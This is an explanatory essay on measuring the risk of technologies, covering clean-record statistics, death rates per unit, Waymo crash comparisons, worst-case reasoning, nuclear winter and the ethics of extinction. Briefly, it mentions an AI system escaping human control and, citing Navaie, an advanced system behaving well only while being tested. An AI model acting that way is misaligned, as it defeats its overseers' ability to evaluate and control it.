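No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, such as a disaster that kills a million people, in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The nuclear record is more reassuring because it is much longer.

Suppose that the chance of the disaster is the same every year, p, and that each year is independent of the others. The probability of n years without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p makes a long clean record unlikely, and statisticians commonly rule out any value that would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives this test is the 95% upper bound:

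(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 3.6% a year for nuclear weapons, where n is 81, and about 53% a year for AI, where n is 4.

These are upper limits, and the true chances could be far lower. The 53% means that four clean years are too little evidence to rule out even a yearly chance of one half, not that an AI catastrophe next year is as likely as not. For records longer than about 30 years, the "rule of three" puts the bound at roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean years. Getting the bound below 1% a year takes 299 clean years.

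Laplace's rule of succession gives a best guess instead of a limit. It starts from the assumption that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years without the event, it puts the chance for the next year at 1/(n + 2), which is 1.2% for nuclear weapons and 17% for an AI catastrophe. But the rule gives 50% before there is any record at all, so the 17% depends much more on the starting assumption than on the four years without a catastrophe. Someone who began with good reasons to think such a catastrophe very unlikely would still think so after those four years.

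The assumption of a constant chance is false for both technologies. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew to more than 60,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen to around 12,000, and the danger was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 than in most other years. If the chance varies, a clean record limits only estimates of the combined danger over the whole period. A 95% chance of nuclear war in 1962 and no chance in any other year would also give a 5% probability of getting through all 81 years. The record is therefore weak evidence about any single year, and historians' evidence about crises and false alarms can add a good deal.

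The problem is worse for AI because the systems of 2026 are far more capable than those of 2022 and many more people use them. Clean years with weaker systems are poor evidence about stronger ones. Developers may also have improved their safeguards, so the chance could have risen or fallen. In both cases the arithmetic shows only how much danger the record alone can rule out.

### Records that only survivors keep

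Records of past harm can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write them. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people therefore underestimate such dangers when they rely on the past. They called this effect the *anthropic shadow*.

Take nuclear war as an example. Let p again be its yearly chance, and let Q be the chance that such a war kills everyone. Anyone who looks back over n years lives in a history without extinction. Among those histories, the share with no nuclear war at all is

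[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − pQ)]ⁿ

If Q is zero, this is the ordinary formula. If Q is 1, the share is always 100%, and survivors see a clean record however high p is. The 81-year bound rises from 3.6% when Q is zero to 4.0% when Q is 10%, 7.0% when Q is 50% and about 27% when Q is 90%. So the shadow makes little difference for wars that would probably leave survivors, but it could matter a great deal for an AI disaster that would kill everyone.

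In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the supposed bias. One way to put the objection is that the formula above assumes survival, when survival is itself evidence. If p and Q were both high, humanity would probably be dead by now. The probability of surviving with a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, whatever Q is, so using all the evidence gives the ordinary bound again. Similarly, someone who has survived 20 rounds of Russian roulette, spinning the cylinder each time, should suspect that the gun is empty, even though a dead player could not have drawn any conclusion. With one bullet in six chambers, the chance of surviving that long is less than 3%.

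Defenders of the shadow reply that people could not have observed anything except their own survival, so they learn nothing from observing it. The reply would be good if someone had searched many planets and shown us only the inhabited ones, because that sample would leave out all the failures. It is less convincing for one civilization judging its own danger, and here the critics seem to have the better case. The dispute is about how to reason from one's own existence, which philosophers have not settled, but four years is a short record on either view.

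### Choosing the denominator

Rates correct for the main fault of totals by taking account of how much people use a technology, but the answer can then depend on the denominator. In the American coal mines that Kunreuther and Slovic cited, which became safer per ton but slightly more dangerous per employee between 1950 and 1970, productivity explains the difference:

deaths per ton = deaths per worker ÷ tons per worker

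Machines took over much of the digging in those years, and a miner's average output rose from about 7 tons a day to about 19. Deaths per ton would therefore have fallen unless a miner's risk had almost tripled. The rate per ton measures how many miners died for the amount of coal produced, while the rate per employee measures how dangerous it was to be a miner. Both rates count only deaths from accidents, so they leave out miners who died of black lung disease.

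Air travel is the most familiar case. British government figures for the 1990s give these numbers of passenger deaths:

| Deaths per billion | Car | Air |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometers | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| Hours | 130 | 31 |
| Journeys | 40 | 117 |

Flying was about 60 times safer than driving per kilometer and four times safer per hour, but almost three times as dangerous per journey. The risk per journey was higher because the average flight covered about 2,300 kilometers and the average drive about 13. These figures are old, and air deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database, which uses aviation as its model for learning from accidents.

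The rate per kilometer is the right one for choosing how to travel between two cities, since the distance is roughly fixed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. The rate per journey suits an insurer who sells cover by the trip, but it is a bad guide for a traveler because it compares trips that aren't alternatives, such as a flight to Spain and a drive to the supermarket. The rate per kilometer is still an average, and a short flight is riskier per kilometer than a long one because much of the danger comes from takeoff and landing.

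A rate per trip can also make a large danger look negligible. In 1978 Paul Slovic and colleagues calculated that about one in 3.5 million American car trips ended in a death. Over a lifetime of some 40,000 trips, that adds up to a chance of about 1 in 100. Kunreuther reported that fewer than 20% of Americans in private cars wore seat belts around that time, and cited laboratory evidence that people felt an accident was too unlikely to worry about. They were right about any single trip, but a seat belt habit lasts for decades, so the lifetime figure is better for deciding whether to form one.

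Deaths per hour of exposure can be used to compare very different activities. In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk", a 1969 article in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr calculated this rate for activities that included skiing, hunting, smoking, flying and using electricity, and compared the results with the activities' benefits. His yardstick was the death rate from disease, about one per million hours, which is roughly equivalent to 1% of a population dying each year. Starr concluded that the public accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that brought the same benefit.

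Starr thought that people deciding whether to do something think more in terms of hours than years. The hour suits skiing, but it is an awkward unit for dangers that never stop. Suppose that skiing kills one person per million hours and that a power station kills 10 of its million neighbors every year. The neighbors are exposed for 8,760 hours a year, so skiing is almost 900 times as dangerous per hour. But someone who skis for 100 hours a year has only 10 times a neighbor's yearly risk. Part of the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks in a study like Starr's can therefore come from measuring risk by the hour. Starr also took the death rates that society had put up with as evidence of what it found acceptable, although people may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't avoid it.

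### Deaths per unit of electricity

For power stations, the usual denominator is the terawatt-hour, about as much electricity as 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Planners can use deaths per terawatt-hour to compare how many people would die if different sources supplied the same amount of electricity. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, has compiled the best-known figures, which include deaths from accidents and air pollution.

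| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Hydropower without the Banqiao disaster | 0.04 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Nearly all of hydropower's figure comes from one event in August 1975, when a typhoon destroyed the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in the Chinese province of Henan. Ritchie's figure uses an estimate of 171,000 deaths, which includes people who died afterward of hunger and disease. Official counts of those who drowned are nearer 26,000. An analyst would have ranked hydropower as far less dangerous in 1974 than in 1976, though dams had not become more dangerous in between. There is a case for leaving Banqiao out when comparing modern dams in countries with strict inspection, but no good case for leaving it out of the history of hydropower as a whole. The dam was also built to control floods and water crops,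 so someone could argue that only part of the toll should be counted against electricity.

The nuclear figure depends on Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor that exploded in 1986. About 30 people died in the explosion and from acute radiation sickness soon afterward. The argument is over cancers among the millions of people who received small doses. To estimate these, scientists usually assume that risk rises in proportion to dose, however small the dose is:

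expected deaths = number of people × average dose × risk per unit of dose

If a million people each receive 10 millisieverts, about the dose from one CT scan, and the risk of a fatal cancer is 5% per sievert, the formula predicts 500 deaths. Around 200,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the extra 500. Scientists who doubt that tiny doses do proportional harm get lower totals, and those who add up doses across a wider area get higher ones.

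Ritchie counted about 430 deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from the Fukushima accident of 2011, nearly all of the latter due to the stress of the evacuation. Nuclear stations had produced roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours by then, so it is easy to see what happens to the rate under other estimates:

| Deaths attributed to Chernobyl | Origin of the estimate | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
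| 430 | Ritchie | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | UN agencies, for the most exposed groups | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | a 2006 study led by Elisabeth Cardis of IARC | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | upper estimate in a 2006 report for Green politicians | 0.64 |

Even the highest of these estimates leaves nuclear power almost 40 times safer than coal. The two would be equal only if Chernobyl had killed more than 2 million people. The comparison with wind and solar is much less certain, because nuclear power's death rate is similar to theirs on Ritchie's count and well above theirs on the others. Coal's death toll is also estimated from a model, in this case of air pollution, so a critic who accepts only identified deaths for Chernobyl would have to drop most of coal's deaths too.

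People argued over this denominator in the late 1970s. Herbert Inhaber, a physicist at Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board, published a report in 1978 that compared 11 ways of producing energy. Inhaber counted the working days lost to death, injury and illness per unit of energy, from mining the raw materials to running the plant. He ranked natural gas safest, nuclear power second, and coal and oil worst, and found wind and solar power many times more dangerous than nuclear. Inhaber argued that sunlight and wind are spread thin, so collecting them takes a great deal of steel, glass, concrete and labor, which leads to more injuries among workers.

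Counting harm over the whole life of a plant was a sound idea, and analysts now do it routinely. But in 1979 John Holdren, an energy researcher at Berkeley, and several colleagues checked Inhaber's calculations and found them very poorly done. They reported arithmetic mistakes, misread sources, labor counted twice and inflated estimates of the materials that solar and wind plants need. They also objected that Inhaber had added to these plants' totals the harm from backup power, including coal, used when there was no sun or wind. Correcting the errors eliminated nuclear power's large advantage over renewable sources.

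The backup alone can produce most of such a result. With Ritchie's modern figures, a system that gets 70% of its electricity from wind and 30% from coal has 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 24.6, or about 7.4 deaths per terawatt-hour. Attributing all of these deaths to wind makes it look nearly 200 times as dangerous as it is. The backup also need not be coal. Including backup is reasonable if the question is which complete system can supply electricity reliably with the fewest deaths, but then the analyst has to treat every source the same way, including nuclear stations, which also shut down for repairs and refueling.

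Inhaber kept defending the conclusion, and the volume containing Kunreuther's paper also has one by Inhaber on the same subject. Modern figures give little support to either side's strongest claims. The figures for solar, wind and nuclear power are so close that a small change in what an analyst includes can reorder them, while coal is hundreds of times worse.

### Driverless cars against human drivers

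Driverless taxis are one of the few uses of AI for which someone has recorded both the harm and the exposure. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. Its record looks bad in incident reports. From May to July, the AI Incident Database added entries for Waymo cars that obstructed an ambulance, drove into floodwater and caught fire after running over a firework, but it has no entries for the human drivers who did similar things.

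The most useful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that American insurers fund. Its researchers began with 736 crash reports that companies had sent to federal regulators between July 2021 and December 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Companies must report even minor scrapes, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. For a fair comparison, the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a person would typically report (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They then compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places and years (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

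Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, Smart Cities Dive reported. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human drivers, despite a common suspicion that driverless cars brake oddly and get hit from behind.

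Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles, but the company has an obvious interest in the result:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. In September 2026, Waymo said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That figure is the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers minus the actual number. It is a minimum because each injury crash hurts at least one person, but it still depends on the estimate for human drivers being right.

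The human figure is the hardest part to get right. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the 82% advantage would be about 74%. It is also easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts its own vehicles, so it should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make driverless cars look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

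Waymo based its comparison on police records for the counties where it operates, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This is less exact than a comparison with people driving identical routes, which is how Quartz (2026) described it. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

Waymo's measured advantage in a city depends heavily on the human benchmark. The IIHS found Waymo's smallest clear advantage over human drivers in San Francisco, at 35%, and its largest in Phoenix, at 76%. (In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than people, on a small sample.) Waymo's own injury data show its largest advantage in San Francisco, at 90%, and a 71% advantage in Phoenix. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crashes. In Waymo's data, its injury rates are similar in the two cities, at 0.67 per million miles in San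 Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while its estimates for human drivers are 6.71 and 1.95. Most of the difference between the cities in Waymo's data therefore comes from the human benchmark. Waymo did better than people in every city with a large sample, so Simpson's paradox doesn't explain the overall result.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating how a city's injuries would change if driverless cars replaced a typical mix of human driving. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would want a comparison with other careful drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those drivers cover. The age of the cars seems to matter little. A study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo found that, across 25 million miles, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and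 90% lower than those for recent models. Robotaxis also travel empty some of the time, when nobody inside can be hurt. That cannot explain the whole advantage, because airbags inflate in empty cars too, and the airbag figures are just as favorable.

These rates are all per mile, so they don't show whether driverless cars will reduce the total number of injuries. Cheap, convenient robotaxis could lead people to travel more. But at Waymo's reported rates, people would have to travel more than five times as far, all in driverless cars, before there were more injury crashes than there are now.

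The biggest gap in the evidence is that Waymo, as it acknowledges, has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes on their own. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND used the same reasoning as for the years without nuclear war. They calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has almost reached that distance, which Americans as a whole drive in about 45 minutes, but some of its crashes have involved deaths. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo was not to blame, but its comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so a test of its death rate needs more than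 275 million miles.

Waymo's cars share software, so a faulty update or a successful cyberattack could affect thousands of them on the same day. Human drivers cannot have this kind of accident. The past rate comes from hundreds of millions of miles in which crashes were separate and mostly minor, so it is good evidence about the next separate crash but much weaker evidence about a failure across many cars at once.

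## Worst cases and harm that cannot be undone

Past crash rates cannot show how bad a failure across a whole fleet of driverless cars could be. A faulty update might stop every robotaxi in a city where it is, blocking traffic and delaying some ambulances. It might also send thousands of cars into traffic at full speed. Whether the worst case is severe congestion or mass deaths depends on whether the second scenario is included.

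### Which scenarios count

A technology's worst case is the largest harm among the scenarios considered, so adding a scenario can raise it but never lower it. People can make a technology look more dangerous by adding scenarios, or safer by dismissing them as far-fetched. A claim about a worst case is therefore meaningful only if it comes with a rule for which scenarios to include.

The loosest rule for identifying a worst case includes anything physically possible, so almost every technology has an appalling one. An airliner could crash into a full stadium, for example. The strictest rule includes only what has already happened. Under that rule, Hiroshima is the worst that one nuclear weapon can do, although later weapons were hundreds of times as powerful, and a brand-new technology has no worst case.

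A common compromise is to consider any scenario above a minimum probability. The three invented technologies illustrate the effect: A is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, B has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 1 million, and C has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion.

| Smallest yearly chance admitted | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Worst case for C | Most dangerous |
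|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 8 billion | C |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 0 | B |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | A |

Any of the three can come first. People often compare worst cases because they don't trust estimates of probability, but they still need such estimates to decide which cases to include.

*Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) describes how regulators disregard risks below a set level. Whether a risk falls below that level can depend on how finely an analyst divides it into scenarios. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and can come about in 100 equally likely ways. As a single scenario, it is above a threshold of 1 in 100,000. If an analyst lists the 100 ways separately, each has a chance of 1 in a million, so they all fall below the threshold and the analysis leaves out the accident entirely.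 Analysts can prevent this by adding up the chances of all the ways of reaching a similar outcome before applying the threshold.

### The maximum credible accident

Nuclear regulators spent decades trying to make a rule of this sort work. In the 1950s, American companies that wanted to build a reactor had to tell the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, how much radiation the neighbors would receive in the "maximum credible accident", the believable accident with the worst effects on the public. *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) explains that companies usually assumed that much of the reactor's core had melted and released radioactive material into the containment building. They also assumed that the building stayed intact and leaked only as much as its designers had allowed for.

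The companies' estimates varied widely. A 1959 AEC report attributed this partly to differences between reactors, but more to differences in engineers' judgment. In *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the AEC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards described the accident it used as a yardstick. All of the core's noble gases escaped into the containment building, along with half of the halogens, such as iodine, and 1% of the solids. The committee admitted that its own reasoning behind these figures was also loose and called the accident "an arbitrary artifact subject to change". It urged the AEC to keep such numbers out of its regulations, because official figures would look more certain than they were and might make companies less alert to dangers nobody had foreseen.

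In 1962 the AEC put numbers in its regulations anyway. The advisers had also wanted some protection against accidents too unlikely to count as credible, so that even the worst possible accident would not kill a catastrophic number of people. According to Parillo, a draft of the rule included this aim, but the final version left it out after several people objected to the wording. The AEC did require reactors to be some distance from large towns, partly because it accepted that accidents worse than the credible ones were conceivable.

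The case for reactor safety depended on the assumption that the containment building would hold. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident would cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission replied that such an accident was extremely improbable, but conceded that nobody knew or ever would know exactly how improbable.

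This assumption failed in 1966, when experts reviewing plans for two much larger reactors, in Illinois and New York, realized that a melted core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment building. The maximum credible accident already included a meltdown, so they could no longer assume that the building would stay intact. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that until then experts had been able to say that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside. From then on they had to argue that a disaster was possible but so unlikely that reactors still counted as safe.

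Once the argument was about likelihood, studying a single accident made little sense. General Electric, which built reactors, complained that the AEC's list of standard accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed judging the whole range of possible accidents and setting a lower permitted probability for larger releases of radiation. He made the limits especially strict for the largest releases because he believed the public minds one big accident more than many small ones. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full attempt to estimate the probabilities.

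People still disagreed about what was credible after the change. General Electric estimated the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when necessary at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called the estimate "nonsense", and experts in three countries put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The AEC's staff adopted an informal goal of 1 in a million for a major accident and 1 in 10 million for any one way such an accident could happen. Wellock points out that nobody could verify that reactors met such goals. By the rule of three, confirming a chance of 1 in 10 million a year would take about 30 million years of reactor operation without the event. All the world's power reactors together have run for about 20,000 years.

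Even so, a bad probability is easier to correct than a badly chosen worst case. A critic could ask General Electric for the data behind its 1 in 400 trillion, but had no calculation to check when a company simply said that an accident was not credible. Engineers nevertheless commonly used this older phrase until the Chernobyl disaster, according to Peter Mounfield, and the American siting rule, in the text FindLaw publishes, still refers to hazards "not exceeded by those from any accident considered credible".

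### How many people a nuclear war could kill

Estimates for the worst nuclear war differ by billions of deaths, mainly because analysts make different assumptions. The highest well-known figures come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and colleagues. In their account, most victims would be far from any explosion. Burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail worldwide. Xia's team used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would have no food two years after the war.

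| War | Warheads | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest case | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, largest case | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and its allies against Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, famine kills about 5.3 billion people, about 15 times as many as the bombs do. That is about 80% of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010, the year of the food data.

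These figures depend on what people do after the war. Xia's team assumed that countries stop trading food and that farmers still feed animals half the grain they do now. Under those assumptions, the largest war between India and Pakistan would lead to 2.5 billion deaths from hunger. If people instead ate all the crops now grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone after the same war. The death tolls could also be higher than the table shows, because the famine estimates leave out radioactive contamination and the destruction of roads, ports and power lines in the countries at war.

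Scientists also disagree about whether the soot would reach the stratosphere, though most accept that the climate would cool severely if a great deal of it did. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly don't. The split dates from the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a country that struck first could ruin its own harvests even if its enemy never fired back. Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory answered that the science was too uncertain to tell.

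Ross sides with the civilian scientists and points out that the weapons laboratories have an interest in keeping a first strike plausible. That interest is a good reason to check the laboratories' assumptions, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises, which depends on how much material in a modern city would burn, how hot the fires would get and how much soot rain would remove on the way up.

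The latest completed official review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), does not resolve the dispute. The US Congress ordered it in 2021 and excluded radioactive fallout, and the committee did no modeling of its own. The committee did take a position on which wars to study. Its four scenarios range from one warhead to 2,000, so the largest has less than half as many as Xia's. It also judged that a country is more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it, which some earlier studies had assumed. According to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*, when the committee presented the review, it asked researchers to concentrate less on extreme cases.

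The committee warned mainly that uncertainty grows at every step from the explosions to the famine. Suppose an estimate is the product of five factors, such as the number of fires and the share of soot that rises, and each has a 10% chance of being twice its best estimate. An analyst who uses the high value for all five gets a result 2⁵, or 32, times the best estimate. If the factors are independent, the chance that all five are that high is 1 in 100,000, so choices that each look cautious can together describe an extremely unlikely war. The chance is higher if the factors tend to be high together.

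Speakers can fairly give 5 billion deaths as a worst case for nuclear war if they add that the figure assumes 4,400 warheads, soot that reaches the stratosphere and no trade in food. A better figure may come soon. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, including the radiation that the American review left out, and the panel will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

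### When everything ties at extinction

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. If we are loose enough about which scenarios count, all three have the same worst case. An engineered virus, an AI system that escaped human control, or a nuclear war worse than any in Xia's study could each kill all 8 billion people, so we cannot rank the three by their worst cases.

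The tie hides differences that almost anyone would care about. A technology with a 1 in 100 chance each year of killing everyone has the same worst case as C, though it is 10,000 times as likely to end humanity. The measure can usefully separate technologies that could kill everyone from those that could not, but it does not rank the technologies within either group.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that nuclear winter is a better model for an AI catastrophe than the sudden missile attack that the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests, because the damage would spread slowly and uncertainly through systems that everyone depends on. If so, a worst case for AI will be at least as hard to calculate as one for famine after a nuclear war, because much of the harm in both cases depends on how people respond.

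### The case for planning around the worst case

Some people would still decide by worst cases, and they have a respectable argument. Their rule, called *maximin* because it maximizes the minimum, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In terms of harm, this is the option *a* with the smallest value of max xᵢ(a).

The argument for maximin is strongest when nobody has a sound basis for estimating probabilities, a situation known as *deep uncertainty*. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls added two conditions: the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes nobody could accept. Suppose two chemicals cool refrigerators equally well, but one costs 2% more and the other might, for all anyone knows, destroy the ozone layer. A government can sensibly require the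 more expensive one without estimating the chance of disaster.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes a related case about AI. Most AI researchers measure average performance, and a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time looks excellent. But the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe, and researchers cannot test for one by letting it happen. An advanced system might also behave well only while people are testing it. Navaie therefore wants safety researchers to put limits on both the size and the probability of the worst outcomes, which is a more moderate position than maximin. Navaie also accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything users might ask a general-purpose system to do.

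The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1975 that nobody could live by maximin outside such conditions. In his example, someone in New York has a dull, badly paid job and gets a much better offer in Chicago, but can take it only by flying there. The plane might crash, so under maximin the person should stay in New York, however small the chance of a crash.

Maximin does not even justify staying in New York, because a bus could kill the person on the way to the dull job. With enough imagination, every option has a terrible worst outcome, and then maximin gives no basis for choosing between them. The same problem arises with AI. A government might ban advanced AI because it could kill everyone, but a world without it might lack the vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic from killing everyone. Defenders of maximin, such as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, reply that only realistic outcomes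 should count. This is sensible, but it brings back the problem of deciding which scenarios to include. Maximin is most useful when one option carries a realistic risk of catastrophe that the others avoid without giving up much. Much of the debate about AI is over whether it fits this description.

### How easily it could happen

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has proposed a different way to decide which bad outcomes to take seriously. In The Philosophers' Magazine, he discusses Alex Honnold, who climbed the sheer rock face of El Capitan without ropes. Honnold was unlikely to die, because he is one of the best climbers in the world and had trained for years, but a single misplaced foot would have killed him. Pritchard holds that the climb was very risky because death could *easily* have happened, even though it was improbable.

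The *modal* account of risk takes its name from modality, which concerns what is possible or necessary. It ranks the ways things could have gone by how much the actual world would have to change to bring them about. A risk is high if the bad outcome needs only a small change. Outcomes that need only a small change are usually also likely, but a lottery win is an exception. Any given ticket is very unlikely to win, even though only a few balls would have to fall differently for it to do so.

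Pritchard's best-known example compares two bombs. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in the next national lottery. The other explodes only if the weakest horse in a famous race wins by a huge distance, a bad football team beats a very good one by at least ten goals, and the Queen of England decides to say a sentence in Polish during her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a 1 in 14 million chance of exploding, and judges the lottery bomb clearly riskier.

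Ebert, Smith and Durbach presented the example to 105 people. More of them preferred to face the second bomb, as Pritchard would expect, but most judged the two risks to be equal. The preference may also have come from doubts about the odds. A bookmaker quoted the researchers 5,000 to 1 against a ten-goal upset like the one in the example, and three independent events at those odds would have a combined chance of about 1 in 125 billion.

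The three researchers reject the modal account, and one objection to it is especially damaging. No world is closer to the actual world than itself, so if a plane crashes, the account implies that the risk of a crash was as high as it could be. The engineer who inspected the plane carefully and called the risk low was therefore wrong. But people need to assess risks before they know what will happen. Pritchard has replied, and Martin Smith argues in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that the objection still stands.

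Ebert and colleagues suggest keeping the probability-based notion of risk and adding a second, based on what would be normal given the evidence. An outcome is riskier in this second sense if it would need less special explanation. Six particular lottery numbers coming up would need no special explanation, but the Queen's Polish and the ten-goal defeat would.

The modal account judges a risk by how little would have to change for the disaster to happen. This test is better for deciding which disasters to take seriously than for ranking technologies. An accidental nuclear war would pass it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, but a more credulous officer might have been on duty. As a ranking, though, the test depends only on the easiest route to disaster, so a power station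 with a thousand easy ways to fail counts as no riskier than a station with one. There is also no agreed way to measure how much would have to change. People who fear extinction from AI think that one system too capable for its safeguards would be enough, while skeptics think that a long series of unlikely failures would have to come first.

### Harm that lasts

People use the word "irreversible" for at least three kinds of harm.

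Some outcomes are permanent. Nobody can bring back a dead person or an extinct species, so the only remedy is prevention.

Other harms come from processes that keep going after the original cause has stopped, such as an epidemic or a computer worm. These can be stopped, but they quickly become harder to stop with delay. If a worm starts on one computer and the number of infected machines doubles every hour, it will have infected 2²⁴, or about 17 million, after a day. The danger depends on how fast the process grows compared with how fast anyone can notice it and respond. Nuclear winter would mostly not sustain itself, since the soot would fall out over about a decade. But the National Academies committee warned that the oceans could stay cold for decades, and that spreading snow and ice might reflect enough sunlight to prolong the cold.

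Knowledge is also hard to get rid of. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and had dismantled them by the early 1990s, but its engineers still knew how to build them. Other countries can still limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb also requires rare materials and large, visible factories. There are fewer such obstacles to the spread of AI. Makrehchi notes that models spread cheaply once a developer has released their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. After thousands of strangers have copied a model, the developer can no longer withdraw it by switching it off on its own computers.

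Releasing a model's weights is an irreversible decision even if nobody ever misuses them. A fatal car crash is an irreversible harm, but a city can reverse its decision to allow cars on its streets. A claim that AI is "more irreversible" than nuclear weapons could therefore be true of the decision to release a model but false of the damage that follows.

### The last one percent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people would say the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

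Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone, and he judged the second step worse than the first. If we count only deaths, the first step is worse. With 8 billion people alive, it adds 7.92 billion deaths, and the second adds only 80 million. But 80 million survivors could rebuild, and the Earth will probably stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If they and their descendants averaged 100 million births a year for only 100,000 years, 10 trillion people would live who otherwise would not.

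Philosophers disagree mainly about whether those 10 trillion people should count. Some hold that an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who never exist lose nothing. On that view, the last 1% is terrible mainly because of the 80 million people who die. Others reply that extinction would also end everything earlier generations had worked for, which could make it far worse than the deaths alone, even without counting people who might have been born.

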